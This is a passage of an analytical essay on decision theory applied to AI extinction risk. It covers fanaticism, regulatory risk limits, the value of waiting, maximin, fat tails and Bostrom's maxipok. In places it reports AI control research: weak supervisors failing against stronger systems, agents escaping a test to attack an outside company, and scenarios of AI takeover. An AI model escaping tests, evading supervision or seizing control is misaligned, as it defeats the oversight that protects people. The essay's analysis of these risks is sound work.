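The philosopher Hayden Wilkinson accepts recklessness, which he calls "fanaticism". *In defense of fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2020) argues that people who reject it have to turn down attractive trades like the devil's. They must also either rank gambles with the same structure inconsistently or let absurdly small differences in probability decide between them. Their rankings may depend on what happened in ancient Egypt, and they will often fail to rank gambles the way they already know they would if they learned more. Wilkinson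 later defended the argument about Egypt against two critics in *Egyptology and Fanaticism*.

Wilkinson's case is narrower than a defence of expected value, since a theory could accept fanaticism and still weigh ordinary risks differently. It also shows only that the alternatives have serious drawbacks. In *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool* (2024), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel instead says that formal decision theory breaks down when values are huge, and that people can stop using it there without being irrational. This is a sensible way to treat the mugger, but it has to explain where the theory stops working. Otherwise anyone who dislikes the result of a calculation can dismiss it by saying the stakes are too large.

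### Are the probabilities tiny?

Yudkowsky has long rejected arguments that multiply a tiny probability by an enormous loss. He doesn't need one, since he puts the chance of doom above 95 percent. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Yann LeCun, likewise says that the comparison with Pascal's wager fails because the probability of an AI catastrophe isn't tiny.

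Most published estimates of the chance of extinction from AI are far higher than the probabilities in philosophers' puzzles about tiny risks, which can be as low as one in 10²¹. The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament, who were among the least worried people to give a number, put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38 percent. That is about 1 in 260, or 31 million expected deaths among people alive today. We can decide whether a 1 in 260 chance is worth worrying about without solving the puzzles. Someone who thinks all these estimates are baseless could still believe that the true figure is tiny, but would have to defend that belief too.

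The reply works less well for individuals. Suppose that spending $100 billion on safety would lower the chance of extinction by 1 percentage point, and that every dollar contributes equally. A $2,000 donation then lowers it by

0.01 × (2,000 ÷ 100 billion) = 1 in 5 billion,

which saves about 1.6 lives in expectation. The forum post *Summary: In Defence of Fanaticism* describes a version of Wilkinson's main example in which the same $2,000 could certainly save one person from malaria. Expected value slightly favours AI safety, even though the donor will almost certainly make no difference.

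The donor might reply that voters are in a similar position, and that many tiny contributions can add up to a large one. They can, but 50 million such donors would together have only a 1 percent chance of preventing extinction, when they could instead save 50 million lives for certain. So a government choosing a policy that would lower the risk by several percentage points is far from Pascal's mugging, but a person deciding where to donate or whether to change careers may be much closer to it, even if the overall risk is 10 percent.

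### What regulators tolerate

Axios observed that almost nobody would accept a 10 percent risk of catastrophe from a plane, a drug or a nuclear reactor. Regulators in some industries have said what they would accept. *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), a guide by Britain's Health and Safety Executive, suggests limits for the yearly chance that an activity kills a particular person. Because extinction would kill everyone, its yearly probability is also each person's chance of dying that way. The table compares the British limits with three forecasts, assuming that the danger is the same every year:

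| Limit or forecast | Yearly chance of death |
|---|---|
| British level that most people would regard as negligible | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Superforecasters in 2022 (0.38% by 2100) | about 1 in 20,000 |
| British limit for members of the public | 1 in 10,000 |
| AI experts in 2022 (3% by 2100) | about 1 in 2,600 |
| British limit for workers | 1 in 1,000 |
| Hubinger (over 10% within a decade) | at least 1 in 95 |

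If Hubinger is right, the risk from AI is more than a hundred times the limit Britain sets on the risk an industrial activity may pose to the public. The superforecasters' figure falls within that limit, but under the guide, an operator must still reduce risks in that range as far as is reasonably practicable. A British factory would therefore have to work to reduce a risk as large as even the least worried forecasters estimate.

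These limits are for accidents that kill a few people at a time. Under the guide, a chance above 1 in 5,000 a year is intolerable for a single accident that kills 50 or more. If that limit fell in proportion to the number of deaths, the limit for extinction would be about 1 in 820 billion a year. No developer could show that it met this limit, so a regulator who adopted it would in effect be banning the technology.

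Aircraft designers have to show that any failure likely to destroy an airliner has a chance of no more than roughly one in a billion per hour of flight. They can do this because they test the parts, know how the parts interact and have records of millions of flights. AI companies have no comparable evidence about superintelligence.

In 2025, Max Tegmark, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, proposed that companies try to calculate the probability of losing control of a superintelligence before they build one. He calls this probability the Compton constant, after the physicist Arthur Compton, who recalled approving the first nuclear test once the odds of igniting the atmosphere were slightly below three in a million. With about 2.3 billion people alive in 1945, that was an expected loss of nearly 7,000 lives.

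Tegmark's own estimate was about 90 percent. He and three students had studied games in which a weaker AI system supervises a stronger one, such as a debate or a search for a hidden flaw in computer code. When the stronger system was 400 points ahead on the scale used to rate chess players, enough to win about ten games in eleven, the supervisor succeeded at most about 52 percent of the time. Other researchers can repeat such experiments, which is an advantage over a guess. But losing such a game is very different from losing control of the world, and losing control need not mean extinction.

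The proposal would make companies justify the risk they impose, as aircraft makers already have to. But it would leave the calculation to people who profit from a low estimate, and someone would still have to decide how much risk is acceptable. Suppose a regulator chose Compton's limit of three in a million, and the chance of disaster would be 1 percent if the company's safety argument were wrong. The chance that the argument was wrong would then have to be below 3 in 10,000. Hubinger says that Anthropic does not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, let alone an argument that reliable.

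## Does irreversibility justify planning for the worst case?

Extinction is permanent, whereas a government that delays a technology can usually allow it later. Some people conclude that we should wait if we don't know how dangerous advanced AI is. Economists showed in the 1970s that this reasoning is sound only if we might learn more and have at least a rough idea of the probability of danger. Philosophers have proposed other rules for decisions in which nobody can supply a probability.

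### Waiting to find out

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, studied whether to develop a wilderness before anyone knows how much people will come to value it. Waiting keeps both options open, because the wilderness can't be restored once it is developed. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, considered a ring road that would destroy public forests around Paris. He proved that planners who replace uncertain quantities with their averages will make irreversible decisions too often, even if they have no special dislike of risk, because averaging ignores the chance to decide differently after learning more.

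Suppose that a company can build an AI system now, for a gain of 10 if it is safe and a loss of 100 if it is not. The company could instead wait, find out which it is, and build only a safe system, for a gain of 9 because of the delay. If p is the probability of danger, the expected values are

build now: 10 × (1 − p) − 100 × p = 10 − 110p

wait: 9 × (1 − p) + 0 × p = 9 − 9p.

Waiting is better if p is above 1 ÷ 101, or about 1 percent.

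If the company learns nothing by waiting, its later gamble has the same risk but a smaller prize, and is worth 9 − 109p. Building later is therefore worse than building now, unless the danger is certain. That leaves a choice between building now and never building, and building now is better if p is below 10 ÷ 110, or about 9 percent.

| Probability of danger | Build now | Wait and learn | Wait without learning | Never build |
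|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 9.45 | 8.96 | 8.46 | 0 |
| 5% | 4.5 | 8.55 | 3.55 | 0 |
| 20% | −12 | 7.2 | −12.8 | 0 |

At 5 percent, waiting is better only because the company learns something. The difference between the two columns for waiting is 5. Economists call this quasi-option value, which the OECD defines as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. At 0.5 percent, even perfect information isn't worth the delay. So saying only that a disaster is possible and permanent doesn't show that we should wait.

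Waiting can be the better choice even if the information it provides is imperfect. Suppose waiting lets the company run a test that never raises a false alarm but misses many dangerous systems. At 5 percent, waiting is still better if the test catches more than 19 percent of them.

The case for delay has exceptions even when people do learn. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that it holds more widely than economists had recognised, but that it can fail when people are very unwilling to accept less now in return for more later.

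### Would a pause teach us anything?

Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, points out that Arrow and Fisher assumed information arrives with time, whether or not anyone develops the land. That assumption is doubtful for AI. People learned that agents can escape a test and attack an outside company because OpenAI was running such agents. If we can learn about dangerous systems only by building them, a complete halt is like waiting without learning.

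The case for a pause therefore depends on what the pause would stop. If companies stopped training larger models but kept studying the ones they had, researchers could still learn how to detect deception or limit what an agent can do. But they would learn less about problems that appear only in more capable systems.

The 2025 Statement on Superintelligence, which calls for a ban until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can proceed safely, resembles an argument for waiting to learn. But that consensus may never come. Suppose the company in the example above has only an even chance of ever finding out whether its system is safe, and never builds it if it doesn't find out. With a 5 percent probability of danger, waiting is then worth half of 8.55, or about 4.3, slightly less than the 4.5 from building now. Supporters of a ban can reply that the probability of danger is far above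 5 percent, which would still make waiting the better choice, but that reply relies on a probability.

### Maximin and its conditions

The maximin rule is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad, and it requires no probabilities. In the example, the worst outcome of building now is a loss of 100, and the worst outcome of waiting is 0. Under maximin the company should therefore wait, whether the probability of danger is 20 percent or one in a billion.

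*Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* distinguishes two less extreme reasons for giving bad outcomes extra weight. A person who is averse to ambiguity can't settle on one probability and so decides as if an unfavourable one were correct. If the company thinks the danger is somewhere between 0.1 and 5 percent, it acts as if the figure were 5 and waits. A risk-averse person gives worse outcomes more weight even when the probabilities are known. If the danger is known to be 0.5 percent and the company gives it double weight, building now is worth 8.9 and waiting 8.91, so the company narrowly prefers to wait. Only ambiguity aversion is a response to missing probabilities, so a risk-averse person could support a pause while accepting the superforecasters' estimate.

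John Rawls made the best-known defence of maximin in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), where he asked which principles people would choose for their society if they didn't know their own place in it. He thought maximin was unsuitable for most decisions but reasonable when people have strong reasons to distrust any estimate of the probabilities, when they care little about gaining more than the minimum it guarantees, and when the other options have outcomes they could hardly accept.

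In 2006 the philosopher Stephen Gardiner used these conditions to define a "core" precautionary principle for environmental policy. He added that the threat must be realistic. Without that condition, the principle would require people to guard against anything they could imagine. Hopster, who defends a precautionary principle for climate policy, says that scholars who disagree about almost everything else in this debate agree on this requirement.

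AI meets the condition about unreliable probabilities fairly well, since estimates of extinction risk differ widely and nobody can check them against similar events. But most researchers agree that present systems can't take over the world, so the condition applies more clearly to superintelligence than to next year's systems.

The condition about gains is much harder to meet. A healthy person with a comfortable income might not care much whether AI makes them richer, but someone with an incurable disease might care enormously about AI's benefits, as might people in a country too poor to pay for doctors. The condition is easier to meet for a short pause on superintelligence than for a permanent ban on AI, because people would probably still get most of the benefits after the pause.

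People could hardly accept extinction, but maximin favours halting AI development only if the worst outcome of halting is better than the worst outcome of continuing. If someone could release an engineered disease during the halt that only better AI could have stopped, extinction is possible under both options. Maximin therefore ranks the two options equally if every possibility counts.

To break that tie, we have to ask which threats are realistic, and that requires some judgment of likelihood. If "realistic" means only that nothing we know rules the threat out, almost every threat qualifies. If it means that the probability is above some threshold, we need at least a rough estimate, although we turned to maximin because we distrusted such estimates. We can distrust them and still apply a threshold, because a person may be sure that a danger is more likely than one in a million without having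 any idea whether its probability is 1 or 20 percent. But being sure of even that much requires some evidence, such as a plausible mechanism or experiments in which current models behave in the feared way.

Gardiner's conditions may not capture all sensible caution either. *There is no core to precaution (2009)* argues that a few practices from navigation match our intuitions better than his principle, and that ranking precautions from weak to strong makes little sense. A captain slows down in fog and keeps clear of charted rocks, and neither habit is a stronger version of the other. People who work on AI could likewise test a system in stages and keep it away from power stations without agreeing on a general rule for catastrophes.

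### Sunstein's objection and his alternatives

Sunstein objects that the strongest precautionary principles forbid every option, including regulation. In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003), he describes these principles as putting the burden of proof on anyone who creates a potential risk and requiring regulation even if nobody can show that serious harm is likely.

Gardiner's conditions offer a way out when only one side faces a realistic and unacceptable threat. If both sides do, Sunstein's problem returns.

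Sunstein supports some precautions. *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006) proposes an Irreversible Harm Precautionary Principle, under which regulators who lack information about the size and likelihood of an irreversible harm should pay to keep the option of preventing it later. It also proposes a Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle, which adds special precautions against the worst case when an outcome could be catastrophic. This second principle relies on both expected value and the distinction between risk (known probabilities) and uncertainty (unknown probabilities).

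The employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" were in effect asking the American government to secure such an option, because developing tools to slow AI is a much smaller commitment than slowing it now. A government that develops ways to verify what other countries are training can decide later whether to use them, rather than risk discovering the danger when it is too late to negotiate.

But the principle doesn't determine how much regulators should give up to keep an option open. In the earlier example, if the probability of danger is 0.1 percent, the company should accept a delay only if it would lose less than about 0.1 points of the 10 it could gain. At 5 percent, it should be willing to lose more than 5. A regulator who knows nothing about the probability could justify a small sacrifice but would struggle to decide on a large one.

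The word "irreversible" is ambiguous. Sunstein (2010) observes in *Irreversibility* that any loss is in a sense irreversible, because time moves only forwards. People may also use the word to mean that an action removes future options, or that it destroys something unique. Extinction does both, but so does an individual death, on a far smaller scale, so irreversibility can't be an argument for only one side.

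### Fat tails

The Harvard economist Martin Weitzman tried to show that extreme possibilities could dominate a decision even within ordinary probabilistic reasoning. *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (Weitzman, 2009) argues that when we are unsure how a system works, we should give extreme outcomes more probability than a bell curve would. If we have only a few observations, the system may be much more variable than they suggest. More data reduce this uncertainty but don't remove it.

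A distribution has a fat tail if the probability of extreme outcomes falls slowly as they get worse. The expected loss depends on whether probabilities fall faster than losses rise. In this invented example, each loss is ten times the one before it. With each step, the probability falls by a factor of 20 in the thin tail and by a factor of 5 in the fat tail.

| Loss | Probability, thin tail | Expected loss | Probability, fat tail | Expected loss |
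|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 trillion | 10% | $100 billion | 10% | $100 billion |
| $10 trillion | 0.5% | $50 billion | 2% | $200 billion |
| $100 trillion | 0.025% | $25 billion | 0.4% | $400 billion |
| $1,000 trillion | 0.00125% | $12.5 billion | 0.08% | $800 billion |
| $10,000 trillion | 0.0000625% | $6.25 billion | 0.016% | $1,600 billion |

As we add rows, the total grows without limit with the fat tail but never exceeds $200 billion with the thin tail. Weitzman called a result of this kind the "dismal theorem", because an infinite expected loss would make the usual cost-benefit analysis of climate policy impossible.

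Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, replied that the theorem holds only if the tail is fat enough and people are sufficiently averse to risk. If we treat the harm of losing everything as unlimited, society should make almost any sacrifice to avoid a one in a trillion chance of it, which resembles Pascal's mugging. The worst case still matters if the harm is finite. If the fat tail stops at $10,000 trillion, the total is $3.1 trillion, and more than half of it comes from the last row, for which we have the least evidence.

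Dethier argues that Weitzman and Nordhaus disagree more about which possibilities we should consider when making political decisions than about the evidence or the theory. This is close to Gardiner's question about which threats are realistic.

If AI killed everyone alive, the loss would be enormous but finite, so the expected loss can't be infinite unless we also place unlimited value on future generations. Weitzman's argument is still a reason not to set a poorly understood risk at zero, but it doesn't show how large the risk is. A ban could also have a fat tail if it left humanity exposed to some other catastrophe.

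### When both mistakes are permanent

Some steps in AI development are harder to reverse than others. A company can switch off a model that runs only on its own computers, but once it publishes the model's weights (the numbers that others need to run it), it can't recover the copies. Losing control of a superintelligence might also be permanent. The argument for waiting is strongest just before a step that is hard to reverse.

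People also die permanently while they wait. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal, rather than to Russian roulette. He considers only the interests of people who already exist, all of whom will eventually die without some medical breakthrough. In his simplest model, launching superintelligence raises their life expectancy even if the chance of catastrophe is as high as 97 percent. A threshold like this follows if, for example, people have 40 years left on average and a successful launch would give them 1,400:

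1 − 40 ÷ 1,400 ≈ 97 percent.

Bostrom does not conclude that a 97 percent risk is acceptable, because the calculation only compares launching now with never launching. A patient who could safely wait a year for a better surgeon would usually do so. About 60 million people die each year, or roughly 0.7 percent of the people alive. Even if superintelligence would have saved all of them, a one-year delay would cause no more expected deaths than a 0.7-percentage-point increase in the chance of extinction. On this simple count, the delay is worthwhile if a year of safety research would reduce the risk by more than that. Someone who puts the risk at 20 percent could easily believe that it would, but someone who puts it at 0.38 percent could not, because the whole risk is smaller than the required reduction.

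In Bostrom's more detailed models, the best strategy under many of the assumptions he tries is to move quickly until the technology is ready and then pause briefly before full deployment. This timing makes sense if researchers learn most from studying the actual system, but it is riskier if the system could escape while they study it. Bostrom also warns that badly implemented pauses could do more harm than good.

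In his introduction to *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom says he left out the perspective of minimising existential risk and other factors that would matter for an overall judgment. In an online discussion of the paper, a critic predicted that people would quote the surgery comparison as general support for acceleration anyway. The reply was that the interests of existing people might be one part of a more plausible moral view, and that it was worth finding out what they implied.

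In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Haggstrom calls the case for accelerating AI abhorrent in present circumstances. At 58, he is among the people faster medical progress is supposed to help, but he worries that AI will kill him before he turns 65. He and Bostrom could agree that deaths from ageing are terrible and still disagree about a pause, because they may expect different results from another year of safety work.

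Waiting also exposes humanity to dangers unrelated to AI. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* weighs the one-off risk of deploying a powerful system against the risks that continue until someone does. In the model, accepting a risk of a few percent could easily be a rational gamble for humanity, which surprised its author. This result assumes that the system would reduce the other dangers. If it mainly helped people build weapons, deploying it early would increase those dangers.

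The powers needed to enforce a ban could also do lasting harm. Governments would have to know who owned large numbers of advanced chips and how they used them, and might need to inspect data centres in countries that didn't want inspectors. Officials could later use the same powers against political opponents. Legislators could give a ban on superintelligence an expiry date, so that it lapsed unless new evidence persuaded them to renew it, but the history of the Patriot Act is a reason to doubt that they would let it lapse. After September 11, Congress gave 16 of the act's surveillance provisions an expiry date, and in 2006 it made 14 of them permanent.

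## Should preventing existential catastrophe come before other goals?

Whether the benefits of a delay outweigh its harms depends partly on whose lives we count. Bostrom argues that anyone who counts future people equally should put reducing existential risk ahead of almost every other way of doing good. His rule of thumb, which he calls maxipok, is to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe.

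### The size of the future

*Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom 2003) begins with an apparent case for developing technology quickly. If 10 billion people could live around each of the 10 trillion or so stars in our supercluster of galaxies, we lose more than 10 trillion potential lives for every second we delay settling them. A utilitarian who wants to maximize total well-being might conclude that we should develop technology as fast as we can.

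Bostrom concludes instead that reducing existential risk matters more than settling space sooner. Galaxies last for billions of years, but our choices can probably delay settlement by only years or decades. If people could use the stars for a billion years, a delay of 10 million years would lose 1 percent of that time, whereas extinction would lose all of it. He therefore considers a one-percentage-point reduction in existential risk worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

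Bostrom's 2003 paper gives the maxim "Minimize existential risk!" His *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) defends maxipok but calls it at best a rule of thumb, since people have other moral aims too. He meant it for people deciding how to do the most good impartially, so it doesn't imply that parents should neglect their children for the sake of AI safety.

In the same paper, Bostrom rejected maximin as a guide to existential risk. Extinction is possible whatever we do, so maximin would have us choose whatever is best if extinction is coming anyway, which Bostrom says would mean partying as if there were no tomorrow. Under maxipok, a policy that leaves a 2 percent chance of extinction is better than one that leaves a 10 percent chance.

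Maxipok therefore requires probabilistic reasoning. Someone who knows only that AI could kill everyone can't apply it, because they also need to know which action makes that less likely. They may not need exact figures to choose between two safety measures, as long as they can tell which lowers the total risk more.

### Are acceptable futures about equally good?

Maxipok ignores how good the future is, provided that we avoid catastrophe. Let an acceptable future be worth V and a catastrophe 0, and suppose we have a 90 percent chance of avoiding catastrophe. We could raise that chance by 0.1 percentage points or make every acceptable future 1 percent better:

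safer: 0.001 × V = 0.001V

better: 0.9 × 0.01V = 0.009V.

The second option adds nine times as much expected value, but maxipok favours the first.

The philosopher William MacAskill and his co-author Guive Assadi made this criticism for the research group Forethought. MacAskill and Assadi (2026), in *Against Maxipok*, summarised a longer paper, *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), which splits the benefit of an action into two parts. If P₀ is the chance of avoiding catastrophe without the action and K₀ is the average value of the future when we avoid it, and the action changes these to P₁ and K₁, then

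benefit = (P₁ − P₀) × K₀ + P₁ × (K₁ − K₀).

An action can do good by making catastrophe less likely or by improving the futures in which we avoid it. Maxipok works well only if the second benefit is nearly always small compared with the first.

In their main example, terrorists could soon use biological weapons to kill everyone. A strong world government would lower the chance of extinction this century from 1 percent to zero, but it would also permanently make the future 5 percent worse by reducing diversity and increasing authoritarian control. Maxipok favours the government, even though the expected value of the future would fall from 0.99V to 0.95V.

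The result depends on the probability that the terrorists would kill everyone. If it were 10 percent, the future without the government would be worth 0.90V, so creating the government would be the better choice. The two options are equal at 5 percent.

Bostrom has acknowledged that the concept of existential risk is most useful when likely futures divide fairly sharply into very good and very bad ones. MacAskill and Assadi call this assumption "Dichotomy". Bostrom suggested that it might hold because many reasonably good civilisations would gradually approach the best possible one. MacAskill and Assadi reply that an immortal dictator might learn what is morally best and not care, or might deliberately avoid learning it.

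Another defence is that goodness has an upper limit, which most surviving civilisations would nearly reach. If 100 billion people lived wonderful lives in peace, few of us would risk their extinction for a small chance of something even better. But badness may have no such limit, since ten times as many people in torment seems far worse, so futures could still differ greatly in how bad they are.

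Dichotomy might also hold if the best use of resources were thousands of times better than nearly all others, because every future without it would be almost worthless by comparison. MacAskill and Assadi aren't sure whether any use of resources is that much better. They also point out that different groups might control different parts of space. If half the stars went to people who used them in the best way, the future would be worth about half the maximum, which is neither near zero nor near the top.

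Maxipok also treats all existential catastrophes alike. Suppose a good future is worth V, extinction 0, and endless misery −V. One project moves a percentage point of probability from extinction to the good future, and another moves a percentage point from endless misery to extinction. Each adds 0.01V of expected value, but only the first counts as an improvement under maxipok, because misery and extinction are both catastrophes. People who fear that an AI might keep humanity alive in terrible conditions have good reason to want a rule that distinguishes misery from extinction.

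A reader of *Against Maxipok* objected that a rule of thumb can't be "false", and that we should ask how often it gives good advice compared with other rules. This is a fair defence of maxipok for choosing between, say, research on AI alignment and research on asteroids. It is weaker for government decisions about a world government or a permanent ban, because those could affect both how likely we are to survive and how good life is afterwards.

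### Would an improvement last?

A future that is 1 percent better may be much harder to bring about than to describe. Laws and moral attitudes change, so an improvement made today might disappear within a few centuries, while extinction is permanent. If the improvement in the first example had only a 10 percent chance of lasting, and was worth nothing otherwise, it would add 0.0009V, slightly less than the reduction in risk would.

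MacAskill and Assadi think some improvements could last because advanced AI could make institutions permanent. People could copy and back up an AI system that enforces a constitution, and check that its goals hadn't changed. Groups that settle distant stars might also be able to defend them indefinitely. MacAskill and Assadi consider it at least as likely that some values or institutions will become permanent this century as that humanity will go extinct.

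That judgment is hard to check. MacAskill and Assadi argue that people who think only extinction has lasting effects should try to ensure the survival of any civilisation that originated with humans, including one run by AI systems. An AI takeover might not end such a civilisation even if it killed every human. This defence of putting survival first therefore gives no reason to make AI alignment a priority.

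### Thorstad's objection

The argument from the size of the future also assumes that humanity will probably last a long time if it survives the present danger. The philosopher David Thorstad challenged this assumption in *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023), pointing out that surviving this century is much less valuable if the risk of extinction stays high in later ones.

In a simple version of his argument, each century we survive is worth v and the risk of extinction is r in every century. The expected value of the future is then

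v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r) ÷ r.

If we could remove all the risk this century but none of it later, the total would rise to v ÷ r:

| Risk in each century | Value of the future | Value if this century is safe | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99v | 100v | v |
| 20% | 4v | 5v | v |
| 50% | v | 2v | v |

In Thorstad's argument, making this century perfectly safe is worth only one century of human life (v), however high the risk is. Reducing the risk by one percentage point is worth v if the risk is 1 percent in every century, but only 0.05v if it is 20 percent. Many people who warn about AI believe both that the danger is high and that reducing it is astronomically valuable, but Thorstad shows that the first belief can undermine the second.

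The usual reply is that we are living in an unusually dangerous period, or "time of perils", and that the risk will later fall. For example, if the risk is 20 percent this century but 0.1 percent in each later century, the future is worth 800v, and making this century safe would raise that to 1,000v. This gain of 200v is 200 times as large as the gain in Thorstad's simple case.

Thorstad doubts that we have good grounds to expect such a large and lasting fall in risk. Bostrom cites a possible reason to expect one from Leopold Aschenbrenner, who suggests that we are advanced enough to build doomsday technologies but not yet rich enough to spend heavily on protecting ourselves. Superintelligence might also protect humanity from later dangers if people can align it. But wealth and AI could also create new weapons, and nobody has a track record of forecasting risks centuries ahead.

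Someone who gives the time of perils a 10 percent chance, and otherwise accepts Thorstad's constant risk, should expect a gain of 0.1 × 200v + 0.9 × v, or about 21v. That is still much more than the value of one century, but almost all of it comes from a scenario the person thinks is probably wrong. Anyone who uses the 21v figure should therefore justify the 10 percent as carefully as their p(doom).

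### People who may never exist

Some people think we have much stronger obligations to people who exist than to people who might exist. On a "person-affecting" view, an outcome is bad only if it is bad for someone. A person who is never born doesn't miss anything, so the absence of future generations isn't itself a loss. Policies that change who meets and has children also change which people will exist, so this view gives later generations little weight when comparing policies.

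Giving future people a little less weight barely affects Bostrom's argument. If 10¹⁶ people could live on Earth in the future and each counted for a millionth as much as someone alive now, together they would still count for as much as 10 billion present people, which is more than everyone alive today. Rejecting the argument on these grounds requires giving merely possible people almost no weight.

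Discounting by date has a much larger effect. Suppose we value each year 1 percent less than the year before. Raising the chance of a good future from 90 to 91 percent is then worth a delay of only about 1.1 years, because

0.91 × 0.99^1.1 ≈ 0.90.

Without discounting, Bostrom judged that reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth delaying space colonization by more than 10 million years. He says his conclusion could hold with some discounting, but it could not hold with a steady rate of 1 percent a year. Most utilitarians reject this kind of discounting because it makes a person's suffering matter less merely because it happens later.

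People alive today may also care about what happens after they die. In an online discussion of Bostrom's 2026 paper, readers objected that people want their children to have happy lives and humanity to continue. A person-affecting view can count those wishes, but a calculation that counts only years of life does not. Bostrom replied that weighing all possible people, as he did in his earlier papers, is even further from how governments make decisions.

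### Bostrom's calculation for people now alive

Bostrom noted in his 2003 paper that someone who cares only about existing people might want technology to develop faster, because it could save them from dying of old age. In his 2026 paper on the timing of superintelligence, he works out the implications for people now alive, which depend heavily on the chance of catastrophe.

His 97 percent threshold for launching now rather than never depends on success adding more than a thousand years to people's lives. If success raised their remaining years only from 40 to 60, the highest acceptable risk would be 33 percent, because a two-thirds chance of 60 years gives an expected 40 years.

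A more detailed model allows safety research to lower the risk while people wait. Bostrom gives these waiting times as the best for people's life expectancy:

| Fall in the risk each year | 5% risk at the start | 20% | 50% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | launch now | launch now | launch now | 35.5 years |
| 10% | launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 15.9 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.9 years |

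In the model, each year of waiting removes a share of the remaining risk. If that share is 10 percent, a 20 percent risk falls to 18 percent after a year. One person in 40 dies during that year, and each would have had about an 80 percent chance of benefiting from a launch. These deaths lower the average chance of benefiting by 0.025 × 0.8, or 2 percentage points, which roughly cancels the gain in safety. If the risk starts at 50 percent, a year of waiting reduces it by 5 points, while the loss from deaths is only about 1.25 points.

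With 10 percent progress, waiting is worthwhile in the model only if the risk starts above about 19 percent. That threshold is probably too high for short delays, because the model's death rate of one per 40 people, or 2.5 percent a year, is more than three times the actual rate of about 0.7 percent. With the actual rate, the threshold falls to about 6 percent. Someone who puts the risk at 10 percent would then have reason to wait, which they would not under the original assumption.

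Valuing later years of life less can also reverse the answer. With a 50 percent risk that falls by 1 percent a year, the best choice in the table is to launch now. If people discount future years by 3 percent a year, the best choice is to wait 29 years. Bostrom adds that a medical breakthrough against ageing would lengthen the best delay, because fewer people would die while they waited.

In his model of safety testing, Bostrom assumes that the starting risk is unknown and gives equal weight to seven values between 1 and 99 percent, which average 50 percent. This is a reasonable way to study how much testing helps, but the average is not an estimate of the actual danger.

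### What maxipok adds to the case for AI safety

Much of the case for AI safety doesn't depend on maxipok. Reducing the chance of extinction by one percentage point would save, in expectation, 82 million people who are alive now, which is enough to justify a large research programme. Thorstad's objection doesn't affect this argument, and neither do views on which merely possible people don't count.

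Maxipok gives priority to preventing existential catastrophe. If we count only people alive today, a health programme certain to save more than 82 million of them should come before the reduction in risk, but if we also count a vast future, the reduction in risk comes first by an enormous margin. Maxipok also gives great weight to disasters that people would survive but never recover from, which counting deaths would largely leave out.

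Whether we count only people now alive or all future people matters most when deciding how long to delay. If successful superintelligence would save everyone now alive from dying, reducing the risk by one percentage point would justify waiting a little over a year for their sake. Bostrom's figure, which counts all future people, is 10 million years. A government would need to give future people something like that weight to justify a ban lasting centuries for a small reduction in risk, but not to justify a pause of a few months that removed several percentage points.

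Maxipok gives little reason to focus on very unlikely catastrophes when people could work on more likely ones. Eliminating a one in a billion danger raises the chance of an OK outcome by one in a billion. Reducing a danger from 5 percent to 4.95 percent raises that chance by 0.05 percentage points, which is 500,000 times as much.

Very unlikely scenarios matter only when we weigh them against ordinary good causes and count vast numbers of future lives, which is the reasoning behind Pascal's mugging. A person can follow maxipok as a rule of thumb without accepting that reasoning.

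In his 2003 paper, Bostrom used a small probability in an expected-value calculation without much evidence for it. He argued that technological forecasts are so unreliable that everyone should give at least about a 1 percent chance to breakthroughs that would let some people now alive share in the settlement of space. He then noted that a 1 percent chance of an astronomical benefit could itself be astronomically valuable. Unreliable forecasts are a reason not to rule out the breakthroughs, but they don't explain why the minimum should be 1 percent rather than 0.01 percent. Someone who gave every imaginable catastrophe at least a 1 percent chance on the same grounds would soon have hundreds of them and no way to tell which to prevent first.
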